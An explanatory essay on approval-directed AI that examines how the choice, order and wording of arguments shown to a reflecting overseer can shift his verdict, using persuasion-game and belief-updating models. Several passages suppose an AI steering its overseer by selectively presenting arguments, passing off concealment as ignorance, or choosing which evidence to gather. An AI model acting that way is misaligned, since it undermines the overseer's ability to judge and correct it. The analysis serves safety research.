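# Choosing and ordering the arguments put to a reflecting AI overseer

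## Approval on reflection and what it leaves open

Reflective approval is the approval a person would give to something after considering it at length, rather than on the spot. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want them to, some researchers have proposed that a system should do whatever its overseer, the person whose judgment it answers to, would approve of after careful thought. The idea is appealing because people misjudge things in a hurry, and nobody has yet written down what people want in a form that a machine could safely follow exactly. But a person who considers a matter at length encounters particular arguments in a particular order and wording, and the proposal is incomplete until its designers specify all three.

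The idea is a form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which describes what is good by describing how to tell what is good. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to make this exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He claimed that the result was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal for an AI that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if the AI pursued it without caveats, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. His proposal relied on what he later described as "a truly outlandish process of reflection".

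### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano made a more modest proposal in *Approval directed agents* (2014). For each action open to it, an AI called Arthur estimates the rating its human overseer, Hugh, would give the action "if he considered it at length", and takes the one with the highest expected rating. The point of the design is that Arthur does not pursue an outcome of its own. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from its makers, whereas an agent guided by Hugh's approval at every step would probably work badly until someone noticed.

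Suppose Arthur looks after Hugh's messages and bank account, and Hugh's brother writes to ask for a loan of £5,000. Hugh reads the message on the train, feels sorry for him and would tap "yes". That is immediate approval. With an evening to think, Hugh might remember that his brother never repaid the last loan, and that his own savings would fall below three months' rent. He might then say no, or he might still say yes. The judgment he reaches at the end is his verdict, which is what Arthur tries to predict.

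Wei Dai, a frequent critic and interpreter of Christiano's work, wrote a *List of resolved confusions about IDA*. IDA is a later scheme of Christiano's for training AI systems. The discussion under the list uses the terms preferences-as-elicited and preferences-on-reflection for this contrast. One commenter illustrates them with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The move its neural network first proposes is like an elicited preference, and the move the program settles on after a long search through possible continuations is like a preference on reflection. The comparison is helpful partly because it fails in one respect. AlphaZero's programmers wrote the search procedure, so "after a long search" has a clear meaning, but nobody has written a procedure for Hugh's reflection.

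*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the same contrast retrospectively. People may come to regret actions that satisfied them at the time, and may come to affirm ones that felt burdensome. The paper therefore scores a whole course of interaction by how much the person, given their preferences at some later time T, would rather have had an available revision of it. A low score means stable endorsement. The score depends on the choice of T, and anyone who uses the measure must also specify how to elicit or infer the later judgment. Because preferences change along the way, the interaction under review partly shapes the preferences used to judge it.

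### What "at length" does not settle

Christiano tried to make his standard precise. In the easiest case he considers, Arthur's builder has a system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. The builder asks it to suppose that Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to rate an action from 0 to 1, and then asks what rating Hugh would give. This fixes the question, the scale and the time, but not what Hugh thinks about in those hours. "Understood the situation" presumably covers the unpaid loan, which is a fact. It is much less clear that it covers the thought that brothers should not keep accounts with each other, or that a request one cannot refuse is not really a request. Hugh may or may not think of these.

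In a later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano writes V(a) for the extent to which the human operator would consider an action *a* good "upon reflection", and points out that a formal definition of V needs formal definitions of both "the operator" and "upon reflection". He calls defining reflection "a tricky philosophical problem". One way to see what is missing is to write out what V depends on:

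V(a) = F(a; o, S, π, w)

The verdict on an action depends on the overseer *o*, the set *S* of arguments he meets, their order π and their wording *w*. Christiano's definition supplies *o*, who is Hugh with whatever values, knowledge and temper he has when he starts thinking. A time limit caps how many arguments fit but doesn't select them. The presentation policy is the rule that fixes *S*, π and *w*. It has to be a rule because a list written by hand would cover too few decisions. Christiano imagines an Arthur that makes billions of small decisions each second, with Hugh hypothetically thinking about each in depth.

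Even Hugh's small problem allows many different reflections. Suppose there are four arguments: the last loan is still unpaid; the brother once lent Hugh money when Hugh lost his job; this loan would pay for a course that leads to work; and Hugh's savings would run low. Hugh could consider all, some or none of them, in any order, which makes 65 possible reflections. If each argument can also be worded in two ways (such as "he never paid you back" and "he still owes you for the last one"), there are 633. Perhaps nearly all of these end in the same verdict. If they all did, the gap in the definition would be harmless.

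An order effect is a difference in verdict that comes only from the sequence of the arguments, with o, S and w held fixed. A framing effect is a difference that comes only from how the same content is worded or described. Path dependence is more general and means that the end point of reflection depends on the route to it. The inputs are harder to separate in practice than in these definitions, because some arguments make sense only after others, and a change of wording can become a change of argument.

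Reflection can also alter the overseer. Christiano noticed early that thinking for a very long time might change his priorities, so that he came to care less about the real world or to believe he was living in a simulation. His remedy was to keep the reflection short and ordinary, a few hours of "sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". This is a sensible precaution against such changes. It is also a presentation policy, though he does not describe it as one, because it limits him to the arguments that happen to occur to him at the desk, in the order they occur.

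### Candidates for curator

Whoever or whatever applies the presentation policy is the curator. For Hugh and the loan, the candidates are roughly these:

- Hugh himself, who thinks of what he thinks of and looks up what he chooses to look up.
- An AI. Christiano suggests that Arthur could offer Hugh advice in real time, or that Hugh could have many assistants. If Arthur does the advising, the system whose action Hugh is judging also briefs the judge.
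- A designer, who decides beforehand that every overseer will work through, say, the same checklist on loans.
- An institution such as a bank or a court, with rules about who may address the overseer and for how long.
- A random draw, which picks the arguments or shuffles their order.

Leaving Hugh to reflect alone may be the most innocent choice for a family loan, but it limits Arthur when he knows more than Hugh does. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the weaker judge limits the quality of the decision. Christiano proposes strengthening the hypothetical Hugh with time, computers, hindsight and helpers. But every helper selects and phrases material for Hugh, so the measures that make his verdict better informed also take away his control over how that material is presented.

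*Abstract approval-direction* seems to offer a principled way to limit which arguments the overseer sees. Christiano says that to guide an AI well, the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows, "and nothing more". This rules out a lot of exotic reflection, since judging one action is a far smaller task than judging an entire future. But the standard is incomplete as a policy for presenting arguments, because it covers what the overseer should know and not the order or wording. If the AI knows more than a person can absorb in an afternoon, someone also has to choose what to leave out. Christiano treats it as an open question whether AI assistants can bring people to understand everything that AI systems "understand".

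He also expects mistakes in this kind of design to be mild. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would do half-hearted work and people would soon notice. That seems right for a lazy overseer, but it is less reassuring for a diligent one who has heard only one side, because his approval would be firm and Arthur's work would not look half-hearted. If a curator chooses what to show Hugh in order to get a particular verdict, the curator is steering him, and Hugh may have no way to tell.

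### Predicting a reflection that never takes place

In most versions of the proposal, Hugh does not actually reflect, and Arthur only has to predict what he would say if he did. Christiano counts this as a main advantage because one Hugh can oversee many agents without spending his own time on it. But Arthur cannot predict the outcome of a deliberation without assuming something about how it goes, so it needs a presentation policy just as much as a live Hugh would. If nobody supplies a policy, Arthur's model of Hugh will still include an implicit one.

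Suppose Hugh would rate sending the money at 0.8 if he remembered his brother rescuing him while reflecting, and at 0.3 if he did not. He would rate declining at 0.5 either way. Let *p* be the probability, in Arthur's model, that Hugh would remember the rescue. The expected rating for sending the money is then 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.5p, which is higher than the rating for declining whenever p is above 0.4. Whether the £5,000 is sent therefore depends on Arthur's estimate of what Hugh would remember during an evening of reflection that will never take place.

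Christiano gives an example with higher stakes. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano proposes that Hugh mark down crossings that were reckless given what Arthur knew, or punish a wrong crossing very heavily. The example also shows that an assumption about what the imagined overseer knows directly affects what the machine does.

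Training an AI on examples of approval requires someone to actually do some of the reflecting. Christiano, who prefers this route, accepts that the reflection will be shorter, perhaps week-long interactions between people and existing AI systems in place of a long hypothetical extrapolation. A recent training method called MONA also uses approval as part of its reward. On AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI risk research, David Lindner, one of the method's developers, agreed with a description in which the system gets two rewards at each step, one for how well it did at the task and one that stands in for how much sense the action makes in the long term, according to humans. The task reward for an intermediate plan will often be zero, so approval provides most of the training signal. Wherever a person gives such a rating, there is already a presentation policy, which is whatever the rater sees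 before scoring.

### Two roles for the verdict

How much any of this matters depends on what the verdict is supposed to do.

In the evidential role, a verdict is evidence of a fact that holds whether or not anyone reflects. Christiano's example is an AI that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If its overseers think for at least as long as the AI does, with at least as much evidence, then the AI can choose as well by predicting their conclusion as by predicting where the diamond is. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes a similar view of moral questions. It treats human preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but not as its final standard, since a discriminatory policy would not become just by being popular.

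In the constitutive role, the verdict makes the answer right. Whether Hugh should put loyalty to his brother above his own security, for example, may have no answer independent of Hugh. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that something is valuable, relative to a person, if and because that person would take a certain attitude to it after some idealizing procedure, such as learning all the relevant facts. Someone who thought that careful reflection reliably detects independent values could accept the "if" but would have to reject the "because".

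The two roles differ sharply when two presentations lead to opposite verdicts. With the boxes, one of the presentations misled the overseer. Someone could open a few hundred such boxes, see which presentation policy leads people to the diamond more often, and adopt that one. With loyalty and security, there is no outcome to check the verdicts against. A defender of the constitutive view has to explain why one presentation has authority over the other, or accept that Hugh's values are to that extent unsettled. Carlsmith himself counts this kind of path dependence among the view's problems.

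Christiano's position has elements of both views. *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection, which seems to make reflection constitutive of utility, at least by stipulation. But a commenter under Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* quotes a remark in which he treats it as "up for debate" whether such a process captures a person's actual preferences. He says it could fail if the reflecting self turned out to be selfish and opposed to the present one, and that there may be no process that succeeds. On this view, reflection is a way of measuring something, though it is harder to say what than in the case of the diamond.

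Ordinary decisions tend to mix the two. Whether Hugh's brother will repay the money is a question like the one about the boxes, and Hugh will eventually learn the answer. How much repayment should matter between brothers is probably not that kind of question. Hugh's rating of "send the £5,000" combines both in a single number between 0 and 1. Arthur sees only that number, so it cannot tell whether a different presentation would have corrected a mistake about the brother or changed what Hugh cares about.

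## Choosing which arguments the overseer hears

Four arguments about a family loan gave Hugh 65 possible reflections, and the number grows quickly as arguments are added. If there are 20 worth hearing and Hugh has time for 5, a curator can choose from 15,504 sets of five and put each set in 120 different orders, which makes 1,860,480 possible sequences. Trying them all at an hour each would take more than two centuries, and Hugh will hear only one before he reaches his conclusion that evening.

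Hugh could perhaps hear all 20 arguments about a loan, and then nobody would have to choose. But arguments draw replies, and those replies draw more. If every argument and reply draws two replies, the 20 become 620 after four rounds, which would take about a hundred hours to hear at ten minutes each. Nobody can certify that a list is complete, because people keep thinking of new moral arguments. It also isn't clear how to count them. "He never repaid the last loan" and "he is careless with money" may be one argument or two, and Hugh will probably give them more weight if he hears them as two.

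Even if Hugh reflects alone, the arguments he considers are a selection, weighted towards whatever is recent or vivid. Every design therefore has some rule of selection, though the designer can look for a better one.

### Everything the AI knows, and nothing more

Christiano's standard in *Abstract approval-direction*, that the overseer should know everything the AI knows "and nothing more", is the most principled rule on offer. His example of a diamond in one of two boxes shows why. Suppose the evidence available to Arthur, the AI, makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A. If Arthur imagines that Hugh, the overseer, has less evidence, Hugh might favour box B, and Arthur would then choose B against its own better information. If Hugh has exactly Arthur's evidence, he would favour A. If Hugh has more evidence, he might know for certain, but Arthur can't tell what the extra evidence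 would show him, so its best guess is still that he would probably say A. Imagining a Hugh who knows more than Arthur therefore adds work without changing Arthur's choice.

Taken literally, the standard would require Hugh to hear far too much, since nearly everything a large AI system knows has no bearing on the loan. "Everything" has to mean everything relevant, so someone has to judge relevance. Hugh can't do that without seeing every item, which the filter is meant to spare him. If Arthur judges, then Arthur is the curator, and Hugh hears what Arthur thinks matters.

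A mechanical test that counts an item as relevant if hearing it would change Hugh's verdict doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose Hugh will lend only if he thinks repayment more likely than not, and he starts at odds of 1 to 4. Three pieces of news would each double the odds: his brother has a new job, has cleared his overdraft and has just repaid a friend. Any one of them alone takes Hugh only to 1 to 2, and he still says no, so the test discards all three. Together they would take him to 2 to 1, and he would say yes. A looser test that keeps anything that shifts the odds would keep far too much. An item's relevance depends on what else Hugh hears, which is what the test was meant to decide.

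The standard is even harder to apply to questions of value, because it is unclear whether Arthur can know that brothers should not keep accounts with each other. If "knows" covers only truths, someone must decide whether the moral claim is true before Hugh hears it, which is what Hugh's reflection was meant to settle. If it covers every argument Arthur is aware of, Hugh has to hear every case Arthur can construct, and a capable system can keep constructing them. Restricting the standard to facts is more workable, but it gives Hugh no help with the moral part of the question, which may be the hardest.

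The reasoning about the boxes doesn't apply to values either, because it relied on Arthur having its own estimate that Hugh's longer reflection could match. Arthur has no such estimate when Hugh's verdict determines the right answer.

### How four true statements can mislead

Suppose a judge thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. There are ten true, independent considerations, five for the claim and five against, each strong enough to double the odds for its side when she updates by Bayes' rule. If she hears all ten, she ends where she began. If she hears only four, all in favour, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. A curator who preferred the opposite verdict could bring her down to 6% with four equally true considerations against the claim.

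Her mistake is to treat the four statements as though she had come across them by chance. Checking them would not help, since they are all true. Suppose she knows that the curator set out to find four favourable items, and that they would have been available whether or not the claim was true. She was then certain to hear this case either way, so hearing it is not evidence for or against the claim, and she should stay at 50%.

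Most cases fall between these two. Suppose a curator could find four good considerations for 80% of true claims but only 20% of false ones. Hearing four then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four, and she should move to 80%, well below 94%. How far a selected case should move her depends on how easily the curator could have assembled one for a false claim, which she can't learn from the case itself.

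Selection can mislead a judge even when nobody intends it. A random draw of four of the ten considerations has 210 possible results. In 100 of them, two items fall on each side, and a judge who takes them at face value stays at 50%, the right answer. In another 100, the split is three to one, which moves her to 80% or 20%. In the remaining 10, she hears only one side. The draw favours neither side, but it moves her away from the right answer more than half the time.

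### The sceptical listener

Economists have studied listeners who do allow for selection. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer purchases. The salesman can report the data precisely, vaguely or not at all, but he can't lie. Milgrom called this a persuasion game and proposed it as a model for courtroom battles and regulatory decisions as well as sales.

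In a simple version, quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the salesman can either prove the number or keep quiet. If every salesman kept quiet, the buyer would guess the average, 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 would do better by proving it. Once they do, the buyer takes silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3 and guesses 2, so a salesman with a 3 does better by proving it too. The buyer then takes silence to mean a 1 or 2 and guesses 1.5, so a salesman with a 2 also proves it. The buyer ends up treating silence as a 1 and so learns the quality in every case. Economists call this unravelling.

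Milgrom's general proof is short. The salesman can always report everything, so any other report must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy can't overestimate on average. If the buyer's estimates are never too low and are right on average, they must be right every time. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", meaning that the buyer assumes anything the salesman withholds is bad. With the same attitude, the judge who hears four favourable considerations would assume that the missing ones are unfavourable.

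So selection need not mislead a capable listener. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) show in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a single interested party is enough to bring out all the relevant information if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and that party's preferences. Competition between parties can sometimes make up for a less capable decision maker, for example when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

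Each requirement is hard for Hugh to meet. To know which way the missing arguments point, he has to know which verdict the curator wants. With a salesman this is obvious. Arthur has no stake in the loan itself, but if its training rewards high ratings, it may have a stake in presenting its chosen action favourably. Christiano lists the worry that such a system's actions would be "optimized so that merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment". If Hugh doesn't know which way the selection leans, he can infer little from a gap in the case. An AI unsure of its overseer's values could also have a reason to leave things out, as firms do in a model that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* describes. In that model, a firm doesn't know whether investors prefer high or low variance in its cash flow, and firms with extreme figures keep quiet because silence is less risky.

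Milgrom himself noted another assumption, that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." When the buyer can't verify it, the salesman can pass off concealment as ignorance. *Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, describes how managers can use this uncertainty to withhold bad enough news from investors. Suppose that, in the game with numbers from 1 to 5, the salesman has no information half the time and can't prove that he has none. Unravelling then stops early. Salesmen with a 3 or more still disclose their number, those with a 1 or 2 stay silent along with the uninformed ones, and the buyer's best guess on hearing nothing is about 2.6. Arthur could likewise always claim, perhaps truthfully, that no further objection had occurred to it.

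The receiver does remain sceptical under some changes to the game. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studied a sender who gathers information in secret and has only a limited ability to misreport it. The receiver is still maximally sceptical and still learns everything the sender discovered, but nothing about what the sender never looked into.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the *N* items, as is usually the case for an overseer with one evening. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable items, and the buyer, expecting this, assumes that each remaining item is no better than the weakest one he has seen. This scepticism corrects for the slant in the selection, so his estimates are right on average. But he can't tell whether the unreported data are slightly worse or terrible, so disclosure is no longer full.

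### How sceptical people are

Real listeners are less suspicious of withheld information than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) ran almost exactly this game with numbers from 1 to 5. The sender saw a number and decided only whether to reveal it. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. Senders nearly always revealed the highest numbers, as the theory predicts, but some withheld middling ones. Those senders gained by this because receivers guessed that hidden numbers were higher than they really were. When the experimenters asked senders to predict receivers' guesses, the predictions were accurate on average.

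Subjects from the same pool understood the game well as senders but poorly as receivers. Most individuals either allowed almost fully for the sender's motives or ignored them almost entirely. An average "degree of scepticism" would therefore describe few overseers, and Hugh may be one of those who take silence at face value.

Receivers made fewer mistakes with practice when they learned the true number immediately after each of many rounds. With delayed or aggregate feedback they improved much more slowly, and when subjects also stayed in one role throughout, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* points out that senders outside the laboratory often hold verifiable information on several attributes at once. The experiment's single number is therefore close to the easiest case. An overseer who rules on loans might eventually learn which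 borrowers repaid, but one who rules on what brothers owe each other gets no such feedback.

### The prosecutor and the rational judge

A persuader who conceals nothing can still get the decision he wants from a perfectly sceptical listener. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who must by law report the full outcome of his investigation but can choose what to investigate: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, what to ask an expert witness. He wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants only the correct verdict, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both start from a 0.3 probability of guilt.

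If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. His best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for three in seven of the innocent. Consider 100 defendants:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence | Total |
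|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the result points to guilt, the judge knows half of such defendants are guilty. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and by assumption she then does what the prosecutor wants. If the investigation flagged slightly fewer innocent people, she would strictly prefer to convict. She convicts 60 defendants out of 100, though she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

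He can't do better than this. A rational judge's beliefs after the evidence must average to her belief before it, a condition that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The judge convicts only when her belief is at least 0.5, so if she convicts at rate *c*, her average belief is at least 0.5*c*. That average must be 0.3, so *c* can't exceed 0.6. In general, the prosecutor can get a conviction rate of twice the prior probability of guilt, until the prior reaches 0.5 and the judge would convict without any investigation. If 45% of defendants are guilty, he can get 90% of defendants convicted.

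The judge gains nothing from his work. She gets 70 of 100 verdicts right by convicting the 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent people. She would also have got 70 right by acquitting everyone without hearing a word.

Her scepticism doesn't help, because no result has been concealed. The evidence that would have separated the 30 guilty defendants from the 30 innocent ones alongside them doesn't exist. An AI overseer could face the same difficulty with a scrupulously honest assistant. Arthur might show Hugh every argument it has developed and still have decided which ones to develop, or whether to ask the brother's last landlord if he paid his rent. Christiano's standard amounts to a rule that Arthur must disclose everything it knows, which doesn't constrain this choice.

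The prosecutor benefits because the judge's decision changes at a threshold. Evidence that lowers her belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0 does him no harm, since she was going to acquit anyway, while evidence that raises it to 0.5 wins the case. If the judge instead set penalties in exact proportion to her belief, and the prosecutor cared only about the average penalty, no choice of investigation would help him. An approval-directed agent's choice of action also has a threshold, even though Hugh gives a rating between 0 and 1 and not a yes or no, because Arthur takes whichever action has the highest rating. A small rise in the rating for sending the money can therefore change which action he takes.

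To support the assumption that the prosecutor reports every result, Kamenica and Gentzkow note that American law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and that medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials in advance. They also prove that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor may conceal results, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he does tell her. More generally, the persuader gains at least as much in their model as in any alternative communication game. So no form of communication could get this judge to convict more than 60% of the time, provided she is rational and the rest of the set-up holds.

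Later work relaxes the assumption that both sides start with the same beliefs. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give the example of a politician who wants more effort from a bureaucrat. If the two held the same prior, no experiment she could design would help her, so any gain must come from their disagreement. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor doesn't know the judge's prior and sees only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. An AI that learns from past ratings is in a similar position, since it sees the ratings and has to guess at the beliefs behind them.

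### Unfamiliar moral arguments

The buyer knows in advance how many items of data exist, and the judge knows that the defendant is either guilty or innocent. Bayes' rule tells them how to move probability among possibilities they have already listed. Hugh may never have considered that a request one can't refuse isn't really a request. If he hadn't, he had assigned no probability to it, and nobody's silence about it could have made him suspicious. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion of how the economic model applies to persuasive AI, one participant suggests defining the possible states by the considerations relevant to a question, but expects this to be "practically impossible in most cases".

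Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, show how a persuader can use this kind of gap. Their seller has a good of quality 2 or 3 that may have an extra feature, and each unit costs $4. The feature makes a good of quality 3 more valuable to the buyer and a good of quality 2 less valuable. If the quality is 2 and the feature is present, a fully informed buyer buys one unit and gets a payoff of 14. A buyer who knows the good might have the feature, but is told nothing about it, would become suspicious. A buyer who doesn't know that such a feature exists learns that the quality is 2, buys two units and gets a payoff of 8, while the seller's income doubles from $4 to $8. The seller has said nothing false, and the buyer doesn't notice that anything was left out.

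Their experiment supports this only weakly. Pairs of participants played 15 rounds in which goods differed only in quality. The feature was added in round 16, and in one group only the sellers were told about it. Full unravelling was less common in that group, as predicted, but the difference was only marginally significant and rests on one round of play. Li and Schipper labelled their draft preliminary and called for further work. The theoretical point needs less support, since people can't draw an inference from the absence of something they have never thought of.

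Even if Hugh hears the unfamiliar argument and finds it persuasive, he doesn't know how much it should change his mind. The judge knows that the investigation wrongly implicates three in seven innocent people. Hugh would need to know how often someone could find an equally persuasive argument for a wrong conclusion, but nobody has measured that rate, and it presumably rises with the skill of whoever is looking. Hugh is also limited in what he can verify. He can check a bank statement and look for gaps in the reasoning of a moral argument, but no demonstration can show him that the argument's premises are true.

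Bayesian persuasion also assumes that the listener's goals stay fixed. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out "affecting Receiver's payoffs in any way", so their prosecutor can change what the judge believes about the defendant but not how much she minds convicting the innocent. Moral arguments often aim to change what the listener cares about. If Arthur persuades Hugh to care more about loyalty, it has changed what he wants, and nothing requires such changes to average out to where he started. The 60% ceiling exists because the judge's beliefs must average out to her prior. Without a similar constraint on values, the theory sets no limit on how often a curator could get the verdict it wanted. Someone who believes that there are independent moral facts could restore the limit by treating Hugh's values as beliefs about those facts. Hugh would then need a prior over moral theories, including those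 he has never encountered.

These failures don't affect every part of a decision equally. Hugh can be as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer about whether his brother will repay. On the moral part, his safest response to a skilled curator would be to assume, as the judge with four favourable considerations should, that a good case was always available for either side, and to keep his current view. That protects him from a slanted case for sending the money, but it also means that an honest reminder of what his brother did for him wouldn't change his mind.

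## How the order of the same arguments can change a verdict

Suppose Hugh hears all four arguments about his brother's loan, and the wording of each is fixed. The curator still has to choose one of 24 possible orders.

That choice produces an order effect if two orders π₁ and π₂ lead to different verdicts on an action *a*, so that

F(a; o, S, π₁, w) ≠ F(a; o, S, π₂, w)

with the same overseer *o*, arguments *S* and wording *w* on both sides. The size of the effect is the gap between the highest and lowest verdicts across all the orders.

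To isolate the effect of order, the arguments, their wording and the overseer's starting point all have to stay the same. If Hugh stops listening once he feels sure, different orders will leave him having heard different arguments, and his verdicts will differ partly for that reason. Wording is hard to keep the same, because an argument that opens with "even so" has to follow another. Each order also has to be tried on Hugh as he was before he heard any of the arguments, so nobody can try two orders on the real Hugh, but Arthur can restart its model of him repeatedly. Experimenters working with real people have to assign them at random to groups and give each group a different order.

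We can treat each argument as an operation on Hugh's current opinion. Order makes no difference when the operations commute, as adding 3 and adding 5 do. Adding 3 and doubling don't commute. Starting from 1, adding 3 first gives 8, while doubling first gives 5.

### Bayesian updating gives the same answer in any order

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a claim by a factor for each piece of evidence, so the order of the evidence doesn't change the final odds. This holds even when the pieces overlap, although the factor for each piece then depends on its position.

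Suppose Hugh gives even odds that his brother will repay a new loan. He then learns that his brother hasn't repaid the last one and is overdrawn. Of borrowers who repay, 20% have an old unpaid loan, 30% are overdrawn and 15% are both. Of those who don't repay, the figures are 60%, 60% and 50%. Hearing about the unpaid loan first cuts the odds to a third, and the overdraft then multiplies them by only 0.9, because most people with an unpaid loan are also overdrawn. Hearing about the overdraft first halves the odds, and the unpaid loan then multiplies them by 0.6. Either way, Hugh ends at odds of 3 to 10, or about 23%.

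So an argument can seem weighty or trivial depending on its position, even when the verdict doesn't depend on the order. If a curator asked Hugh which argument had moved him most, his answer would change with the order, but that alone wouldn't show that the order had changed his verdict.

The result applies only to the end of the sequence, so order still matters if Hugh has to act halfway through. It also holds only if the order itself carries no information. If Hugh knows that Arthur always opens with its best argument, he can infer from a weak opening that the rest are weaker still. A different order would then give him different evidence, so he would be right to reach a different verdict.

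### Jeffrey's rule and uncertain evidence

In the example, Hugh learns each fact for certain. As *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* explains, the traditional Bayesian picture pairs every experience with a proposition that the person then treats as known, which leaves open what to do when experience makes nothing certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If an experience changes the probability of a proposition E to *q*, the new probability of any claim H is

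P_new(H) = q × P(H given E) + (1 − q) × P(H given not-E)

Suppose Hugh thinks his brother is 90% likely to repay him if he has a new job and 40% likely if he hasn't. A phone call on a bad line leaves Hugh 80% confident that his brother has the job, and then a glimpse of a letter leaves him 30% confident. His probability of repayment ends at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 55%. If the letter comes first and leaves him 30% confident, and the call then leaves him 80% confident, his probability of repayment ends at 80%. The later experience seems to erase the earlier one, and some philosophers took this as a defect in the rule.

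The philosopher Marc Lange replied to them in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* (2000), arguing that the two sequences don't contain the same experiences in a different order. Suppose Hugh began at 50% on the job. In the first sequence, the letter takes him from 80% down to 30%, which divides the odds by more than nine. In the second, it takes him only from 50% to 30%, which divides them by about 2.3, so the letter must be much clearer in the first sequence. If each experience instead has a fixed strength, so that the call always multiplies the odds by 4 and the letter always divides them by 28/3, Hugh ends at 30% in either order.

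This matters when training a system on Hugh's ratings. If he is at 80% after an argument, that rating depends on both the argument and where he started. A model that treated the 80% as the argument's effect would predict order effects that Hugh doesn't have. To avoid this, it would need to record where he started and how far the argument moved him.

But Lange's reply doesn't rule out order effects in how Hugh forms *q*. If the phone call leaves him expecting good news, he may read the same smudged letter more generously. Jeffrey's rule takes *q* as given and doesn't determine whether Hugh was right to arrive at it. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* gives the example of someone who becomes confident of a stock-market crash by looking at tea leaves. Something has to forbid this, and Jeffrey's rule by itself doesn't.

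### A model in which the last argument wins

People may not combine arguments by multiplying odds. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, describes Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model, in which people anchor on their current position and adjust it for each new piece of information. The size of the adjustment depends on the anchor, so when the current belief is higher, negative information lowers it more and positive information raises it less. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) calls this a contrast or surprise effect.

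Let Hugh's support for sending the money be a number between 0 and 1, and give each argument a strength *s* on the same scale. Leaving out the constants that make some people more sensitive than others, the rules are:

- For an argument in favour, new = old + s × (1 − old).
- For an argument against, new = old − s × old.

Hugh starts at 0.5 and hears one argument for and one against, each of strength 0.5. If the argument for comes first, his rating rises to 0.75, and the argument against then halves it to 0.375. If the argument against comes first, his rating falls to 0.25, and the argument for then raises it halfway to 1, to 0.625. The later argument counts for more, which is called a recency effect. If Hugh rates declining at 0.5, as in the earlier example, Arthur keeps the £5,000 after the first order and sends it after the second.

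The gap between the two results is 0.25, the product of the two strengths. The gap is the same wherever Hugh begins, so a firm prior opinion does not reduce it. When all the arguments point the same way, there is no gap, because each argument in favour removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1, and the fractions left over have the same product in any order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this prediction to auditors, who test a company's accounts one piece of evidence at a time. In experiments reported in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), recency appeared with conflicting evidence, grew with the difference in value between the pieces, and persisted after training.

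Longer reflection doesn't help either. If two sides took turns forever with arguments of strength 0.5, Hugh would end up alternating between one third and two thirds, depending on which side spoke last. It may help to ask him for an estimate less often. Adelman and colleagues describe the model for the case where a person gives an estimate after each piece of information. If Hugh instead waited until both sides had finished and adjusted once for their net weight, which is zero, he would stay at 0.5.

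### A model in which the first argument wins

Now suppose Hugh resists whatever contradicts him. He keeps a running total that starts at 0 and is positive when he leans towards sending the money. Each argument is worth 1 point for its side, or half a point if it goes against his current leaning.

If Hugh hears an argument for and then an argument against, he moves to +1 and then to +0.5. In the opposite order, he moves to −1 and then to −0.5. This is primacy, because the first argument has its full effect and weakens the one after it. After one argument for, Hugh needs two equal arguments against to return to undecided and a third to reach a verdict against.

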